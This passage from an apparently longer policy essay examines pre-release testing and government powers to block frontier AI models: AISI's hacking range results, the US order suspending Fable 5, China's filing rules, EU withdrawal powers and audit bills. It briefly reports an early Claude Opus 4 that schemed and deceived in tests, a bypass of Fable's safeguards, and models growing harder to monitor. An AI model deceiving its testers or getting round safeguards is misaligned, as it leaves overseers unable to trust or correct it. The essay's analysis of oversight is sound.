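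The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best-equipped outside tester. It is a research organisation inside a government ministry, set up in 2023 to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI. It studied more than 30 leading systems in about two years. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes its hardest hacking test so far.

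Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and did not plant a way in. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to get control of the Windows systems in the research department.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
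| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier test, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, only in April. AISI found that it succeeded in just 3 of 10 attempts.

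The new test had some limits. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. Nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main security features for technical reasons. The simulation also left out cloud services, which real companies rely on heavily. A capable security team might well have caught the models, but these limits do not explain why both Astra models succeeded every time and the older model never did.

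### What AISI could and could not decide

Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI explained that one way to reach that threshold is to carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. AISI's test came close to checking whether Astra could do this. In the Forum's terms, it tested robustness, because AISI used its own method.

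The release decision, however, depended on the safeguards, because OpenAI's policy allows it to release a very capable model if its safeguards are good enough. AISI tested both models with their hacking safeguards switched off. That was the right way to find out what the models could do, but it could not show whether customers would be able to misuse them. Even if AISI had held a veto, it could not have decided whether to use that veto from this test alone.

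AISI also published its findings about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, too late to affect the original decision. That left the models' potential victims to act on them, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to review their risk assessments.

Ordinary customers cannot switch off a model's safeguards, so AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to run the test. OpenAI may have cooperated more readily because AISI could not overrule it, which would fit Aghion and Tirole's model. If AISI could block releases, developers might negotiate over every test or hand over only what the law required. AISI would then need a legal right to the same access along with its veto, or it could end up knowing less than it does now.

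Testers also depend on developers for permission to publish. METR noted in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Readers could not check whether these staff had changed anything important.

Different testers can give different impressions of the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's own challenges. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. On AISI's network, results went from complete failure with Sol to complete success with Astra. Both sets of results are consistent with a large improvement. But if a release had depended on passing one of these tests, the choice of test could have decided the outcome, and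 the developer would have had good reason to argue for the one its model could pass.

### Releases that changed after outside tests

The clearest case of outside advice against a release concerns Claude Opus 4. Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version that month instead. Apollo's advice may have contributed, but Anthropic had found related problems itself and might have made the same changes anyway.

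Outside testers have also got developers to fix safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that a US government testing centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The centre found the flaws after ChatGPT Agent had gone on sale, so the fixes did not delay its release. AISI had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around the safeguards on its products, and these led to further fixes.

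In both cases the developer had good reasons to act on the advice. No company wants to sell a product that strangers can hijack, and a one-day fix causes little delay. Liberia's mining adviser likewise did well without a veto. A flaw that would take three months to fix while competitors keep selling is a harder case. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators embedded in the company, but will accept the rest of a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. If a company let an outsider delay its releases and its rivals did not, it alone would bear the losses from each delay, and some of its customers would buy a rival's model in the meantime.

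## Governments that can block an AI release

A government could remove this disadvantage by making every developer wait under the same rules. In June 2026, the US government instead used a letter to force one company to take its newest models offline, and two weeks later it asked another company to hold back its next release.

### The executive order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos was unusually good at hacking had alarmed Washington. President Donald Trump called off a first attempt to sign an order on the subject because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies sixty days to design a voluntary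 framework with four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of hacking ability and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and they get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

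The order gives the government no power to refuse a release, so on paper the framework can produce only an advisory opinion. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the framework authorises mandatory licensing. The legal site Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from an existing or new statute. The threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also very good at hacking.

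### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. The American and British governments reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'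 nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### Was it an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. These letters take effect at once and usually stay secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent them to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. But Commerce had never before used one to cut off a running AI model.

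Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis uncertain. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it meant. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

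A more basic difficulty is that Fable's customers do not receive the model. Its weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is released. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

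Commerce could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. An expert can sometimes recover the code programmers wrote from a finished program, but the rules don't treat handing over the finished program as this kind of release.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the legal framework is at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But he adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software.

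### The evidence and the two accounts

Commerce gave no details of its concern in the letter, and Anthropic said the government had described its evidence only verbally. The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

The administration's account came mostly from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

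Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's fuller account of 30 June, disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

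The public evidence favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from Anthropic. The government never published the evidence it relied on, so outsiders cannot check Sacks's claim. If officials hear on a Friday that a model on sale to millions may help people build weapons, they have a reasonable case for stopping it first and checking afterwards. That case gets weaker each day, because comparing Fable with older models does not take nineteen days.

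### Conditions for its return

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The government published only a short reason. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which refers to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models but does not say how those risks had changed.

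Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick said the company had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so the next developer in this position cannot use them as a guide.

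Commerce used the block to obtain changes to a product and promises about later ones, which went beyond what Montesquieu called the power to reject. But it did not write the new filter or choose the company's next model.

### Nobody ruled on the order

Anthropic disputed the order but complied and negotiated. On 23 June, one of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once Fable was back. Rejected candidates for Ukraine's anti-corruption court have the same timing problem.

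A court might have ruled on the block if it had lasted longer, but the grounds for a challenge are narrow. The export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies, so a developer would mainly have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. The executive order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce.

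### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 that month. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to start with a few approved partners instead. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reported that there would be 20 partners, and that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access customer by customer.

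The government did not cite a law, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the limit as voluntary. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said the model was below the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking, but gave uncertainty about what the model could do as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

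Officials finished the framework by early August and told a few companies that the government would not publish it. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry worried that other companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process productive. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the company has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place.

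Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text of the framework. The government had reached an agreement with it in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that officials sent on 30 October, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what the public still does not know, including which models are covered and whether a developer in the programme may also share its model with foreign governments.

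### Why analysts call it licensing

Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the president now decides what standards the most advanced models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. Writers on the right agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, says its author predicted when Trump signed the order that it would lead to compulsory approval in practice.

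The argument depends on combining two powers. A developer can legally ignore the framework, but Commerce has shown that it can take a model off the market within hours, so a request from the White House carries an implicit threat. Publius expected much of a veto's effect to come from the threat of its use.

The threat may not explain everything OpenAI did, because the company had its own doubts about the model. But Altman publicly called the limited launch bad news and said the government had requested it, which suggests OpenAI would not have limited the launch on its own.

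An ordinary licensing law would protect companies better than the American approach does, because applicants would know what to submit, when to expect an answer and where to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the American approach the worst kind of licensing because it is arbitrary and can take effect after customers already rely on the product.

### The case for a government veto

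The best argument for letting a government block an AI release is that it can act quickly. Commerce stopped Fable three days after its release, whereas PIP sold defective breast implants for about nine years. Speed also matters more for software that can attack other software, because an attacker needs only a few hours with it to do damage.

The government also has information that private testers lack. The NSA knows about undisclosed weaknesses in important systems and can test a model against them. If it published its tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which weaknesses it was worried about.

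A government can enforce its decision, unlike the joint board that Microsoft reportedly bypassed. Anthropic disagreed with the Commerce Department's decision but complied the same evening.

Temporary blocks also do less harm than permanent ones, since nineteen days without Fable hurt its users far less than losing it permanently would have. But a temporary block is less beneficial if the danger returns with the model, so it is mainly useful if someone uses the time to fix something. In this case Anthropic fixed the bypass, though if its tests were right, the bypass was never very dangerous.

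### The case against

The government could keep the NSA's test questions classified and still publish how long a review lasts, who decides and what a company can do if it disagrees. The need to protect intelligence therefore justifies only a small part of the secrecy around the framework.

The government also treated companies very differently, sending OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order after its launch. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and the two were still in court. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the export order.

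This does not prove that politics drove the decision. Officials also restrained OpenAI two weeks later, and the Center for American Progress, which deeply distrusts this administration, concedes that another administration might have done the same to Mythos. But nobody can tell whether politics drove it. By contrast, a Ukrainian candidate whom the foreign experts reject gets written reasons and can at least argue that the decision is unfair.

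Future abuse of this power may be a bigger danger than anything that happened in June. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which could eventually include limits on speech. The Center for American Progress imagines officials letting one political party use a new model before an election but not the other.

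Rozenshtein, the Center for American Progress and Anthropic all want Congress to write a statute. A few days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. A proposal in War on the Rocks, a national security site, would let officials act in an emergency, but only with written findings, strict time limits and court review.

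Under that proposal the government would have to prove the danger, whereas Merrell had to prove that thalidomide was safe. Putting the burden of proof on the government protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it will let some dangerous models through when the evidence is uncertain. If American courts treat a model's answers as protected speech, the Constitution would probably require any licensing law to put the burden on the government and to provide clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge.

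### Who would do the testing

The Commerce Department, which ordered Fable offline, also has its own AI testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has agreements to test models before release, including one with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable and found them extraordinarily strong.

CAISI's budget is roughly $15 million a year, about twice what the United Auto Workers paid its monitor in the latest year. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, that budget would pay for fifty specialists and leave nothing for computers.

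OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips in an automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At a rental price of one to two dollars an hour, the search would cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million, or 5% to 9% of CAISI's annual budget, for one kind of test on one family of models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and CAISI also deals with other developers.

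The NSA has far more money and makes the formal decision about which models are covered, so the government's capacity gap is probably smaller for hacking than for biology or for models that deceive their users. Anthropic has also promised staff and computing power for government tests. That would help, but the tester would then rely partly on resources from the company it is testing.

War on the Rocks distinguishes creating an evaluator from creating the authority to act on its findings. In June the government had some of both, but nothing required Commerce to ask CAISI before sending the letter.

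### China's registration system

China wrote down its rules for generative AI in 2023. A company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the public in mainland China goes through roughly these steps:

1. It assesses its training data and its model against a published standard covering 31 risks. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when assessors try a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.
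2. It sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.
3. That office checks the file, tries out the service and passes the application to the national regulator.
4. If the regulator is satisfied, it issues a filing number, which the product must display.

A company that only builds an app on somebody else's registered model can use a shorter procedure at the provincial office.

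More than 700 models had completed China's filing process by the end of 2025, according to a Lawfare article, or about 25 a month since the rules began. The article uses this record to rebut the common claim that China is racing ahead without regulation while the United States debates.

China's regulator can reject a service for failing the tests, using unlawful training data or producing banned content. Banned content includes discrimination, false information and anything that undermines state power or the socialist system. The regulator publishes lists of the services that passed but not of those it refused, so the share it rejects is unknown. The James Madison Institute describes the system as a licensing regime in which the government can veto what AI products tell Chinese citizens.

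A written test with a 90% pass mark is fairly predictable, and a provincial office can apply it without many experts. It suits political censorship because the authorities already know which answers they object to. It would work less well for hacking or other abilities the testers have not anticipated. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on a simulated network, which a list of questions could not replace.

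### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the Act's threshold for the most powerful models, normally 10²⁵ calculations in training. It must also assess the model's risks and report serious incidents.

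The Commission can step in later. Its AI Office can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists issues a warning, the office can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It may then discuss the problem with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. If that fails, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

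The Act calls this last step a request, but a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. On paper, Washington's framework and the Commission's measures both begin with a request, but EU law specifies the penalty for refusing.

These powers began on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, and the Commission does not seem to have ordered any withdrawal since. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, mainly delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, partly because the technical standards were not ready. They do not delay the Commission's powers over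 general-purpose models, and would give its AI Office sole charge of most products whose maker also built the underlying model.

The law is much clearer about the procedure for intervening than about the grounds for it. The Commission has to show a "serious and substantiated" concern about a systemic risk before it can demand measures against that risk, and nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough. The procedure is also slow by design. Each step protects the company from an arbitrary decision but also leaves a dangerous model on the market for longer.

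| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government checks | Before release if the developer agrees | Before a public launch | Mostly after release |
| Main concern | Hacking | Banned content | Serious risks across the EU |
| Are the criteria public? | No | Yes, in detail | Yes, in broad terms |
| If the government does nothing | The release goes ahead | The service stays blocked | The release goes ahead |
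| Who loses access after a block | Everyone, in the case of Fable | The public in mainland China | Customers in the EU |

### Users in other countries

The Commerce Department aimed its order at foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. A company that verified its customers' nationality in advance could obey a similar order by cutting off foreign customers and continuing to sell to Americans. The partial return of Mythos 5 came close to this, since the government let American organisations regain access before Anthropic's international partners.

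This loss of sovereignty differs from that of Ukraine and Liberia, whose governments had agreed to an outside veto, even if under pressure, and could end it. Governments such as India's and Australia's had no agreement to withdraw from when their citizens lost access to Fable. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes an expert who expected the order to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific. In India, Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats the American measures as a question of AI sovereignty, since a country that depends on foreign models can lose them through a decision it has no part in.

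The order also applied to people who could have helped to solve the problem. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to the model they were supposed to fix. Read literally, the order also barred the British institute that had helped to test Fable's safeguards. An outside check on AI that relies on cooperation between countries will not work well if one country can lock out another's testers without notice.

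Other countries also offer substitutes. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's test, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit. If that result is right, attackers could have used Kimi to do the same throughout the nineteen days Fable was offline. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, warned that American limits could shift foreign sales to Chinese companies. Customers who switch would be using models that Washington cannot turn off.

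Fable was easy to stop because it ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Many Chinese developers, however, publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. An order like the one of 12 June could stop a developer from distributing more copies, but it could not switch off copies people had already downloaded.

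## Proposals for independent auditors of AI release decisions

A government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, which is a good reason to check models before release. Several American proposals would have independent auditors inspect developers, but most wouldn't let the auditors stop a release.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for what an AI audit should involve. It proposes that private auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, its defences against theft and how its managers make safety decisions. Testing only the finished model would miss most of this.

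The plan grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor relies on | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides about a particular system | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, fewer company statements, a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
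| AAL-3 | Still less taken on trust | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Today's auditors cannot rule out that a developer is deceiving them about something important. The FAA was in much the same position when it largely accepted Boeing's description of MCAS.

Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A new programme would accredit auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw the accreditation. Brundage and colleagues leave open who should pay, but they call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer.

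The plan relies largely on insurers and government buyers to get developers to accept audits. A company that did badly in an audit might lose a contract or its insurance cover, but the result would not by itself block a release. Several of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other testing groups, so they know the work well, and their employers would also gain business from the plan.

### The FRONTIER Act

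In June 2026 members of Congress Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Lau, Frame and Lennett report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it would have required outside audits of the largest developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Department would have overseen the auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The sponsors later split the draft into smaller bills and put its safety rules into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

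The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether their frameworks are good enough, which is much harder than checking whether they follow them.

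A new under secretary of commerce would license the IVOs, but each developer would choose its own. The IVO could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, as far as its work reasonably required. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain its response, and the IVO would have another seven to assess whether that response was adequate. But the bill does not directly oblige the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations.

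The procedure is tougher for an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term roughly means a present or impending danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

1. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary decides that there is no time.
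3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it on a fresh finding, and the developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

An IVO could therefore warn about a model, but only the secretary could stop it. The bill doesn't require an IVO to assess each model before release. The under secretary could order an extra assessment after a major change, but otherwise a company could release a model between two reports. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026.

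Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That would prevent some repeats of the June order against Fable 5, but an official who gave a different reason, such as foreign access, could argue that this limit did not apply.

### Proposals for a check before every release

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, objects that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the earlier draft requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before its release. Sexton wants a mandatory review that would keep models that fail it off the market. Either licensed IVOs or CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could carry out the review. Sexton would raise CAISI's budget to at least $100 million a year, nearly seven times its present level. The June draft would have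 authorised that amount, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review AI releases. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, so the NSA would effectively have a veto. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

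| Proposal | Who picks and pays the checker | Who approves the checker | What the checker sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Developer picks, within limits; payment left open | An accreditation programme | Confidential information, depending on the level | Customers and insurers may react |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer | No licence needed | Records, staff and systems | Developer publishes a redacted report |
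| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer | Commerce Department | Records, staff and systems | Recommendations, or referral to the secretary |
| American AI Security Act | Congress picks the NSA; public money | No licence needed | The model, training details, safety tests and release plans | Release waits for changes |
| Third Way | Depends on whether CAISI or an IVO does it | Government, if it is an IVO | Enough for a full evaluation, with classified advice | No release |

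### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of the federal bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. By the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico coverage cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

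Trahan's changes would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This would close part of the gap between an IVO's advice and an emergency order. The changes would also leave stricter state laws in place, whereas the original bill would override state rules on AI audits.

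Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers, which will take place annually from 2028. California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Illinois auditors will check whether developers comply with their safeguards, so their role looks much closer to reporting on compliance than to vetoing releases.

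Developers have also made their own promises. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a team of outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Evaluators who work in the office every day might well notice problems that a six-monthly report would miss, but they could not stop a launch.

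### Who would control an auditor with a veto

Large developers and safety advocates both support outside audits, as the Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo told Saxena. They are less likely to agree on letting an auditor delay a launch. The main argument for a veto is that developers may ignore advice when following it is expensive.

A private veto might also keep politicians out of release decisions. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for using specialists' expertise and leaving the Commerce Department to step in only when catastrophe is imminent. But the commerce secretary would still decide whether to block a release. Giving IVOs the veto would move that decision to them, though an administration could still pressure them because the secretary appoints the under secretary who licenses them. The bill lists the grounds for revoking a licence, which would help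 an IVO resist.

Developers might have more influence over IVOs than the government would. If six companies were large enough to need an IVO and three IVOs shared them equally, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its income. The bill itself does not stop a developer from changing IVOs after a harsh report, although the Commerce Department could forbid this by regulation. A veto would make a lenient IVO even more valuable to a developer. The Gujarat experiment suggests assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a common pool, but none of these bills would do so.

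Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". But under the FRONTIER Act, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct. There is a case for this limit, since few firms would audit a model if one mistake could cost them billions. But the limit also removes the threat of damages that TÜV Rheinland faced over breast implants.

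The threat of losing a licence would replace some of that pressure. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This rule suits an adviser, but an IVO with a veto could not rely on the exception, because it could have refused the release. It might then block too many releases, like a drug reviewer who expects blame only for approving a bad drug.

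### What an auditor can find out

Under the bill's safety standard, a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $100 billion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected harm is $5 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably determine which probability is right, so two honest auditors could easily disagree.

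Some tests are also getting harder to run. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models are becoming harder to monitor. If that continues, an auditor will need more time and skill to learn as much about each new generation of models as about the previous one.

A supporter of a veto can reply that weak tests are a reason for caution, as weak evidence was for Frances Kelsey. But Merrell could have run the missing studies. If no study could show that an AI model is safe enough, requiring the developer to prove it would amount to a ban.

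Secrecy makes the auditor's job harder. Developers worry that an auditor will leak their methods, especially if it also works for a rival. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Private auditors may also lack access to government intelligence, and Gottheimer argues that they lack both the security clearances and the capacity to replace an official review. Secrecy also makes a veto harder to assess, because outsiders need to know why an auditor blocked a model to judge whether the decision was fair. The auditor could publish its reasons and keep the test questions secret.

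The government would also need people to supervise the auditors. The essay *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for creating an under secretary but authorising no budget for licensing IVOs. The fees the bill would collect cover only the register of developers.

### Deadlines and competitors

A time limit protects a developer from an auditor who never finishes, but it may also make the review worse. Under a 1992 law, the FDA agreed to target dates for its reviews in return for fees from drug companies. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the agency approved unusually many drugs in the two months before a deadline. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were about five times as high for these drugs as for others. Withdrawals were rare, so the real difference could be much smaller.

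The FDA disputed the study, saying that the data contained errors and that the agency's own analysis did not support the conclusion. Even if the pattern is real, part of it could be because difficult cases take longest and so tend to be decided near the deadline. The evidence is too weak to show that deadlines cause bad approvals, but it is a reason to be careful with a 30-day limit for AI models, especially if the release goes ahead when the answer is late.

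Developers also fear losing customers to rivals that face no veto. A federal law would mostly solve this problem within the United States, but under the FRONTIER Act, whether a company needs an IVO depends on its revenue and spending, so a smaller company with an equally dangerous model could avoid one. Foreign developers are harder to cover. An American company would probably lose few customers from a month's delay if its model were well ahead of foreign ones, but considerably more if customers could get a similar model elsewhere.

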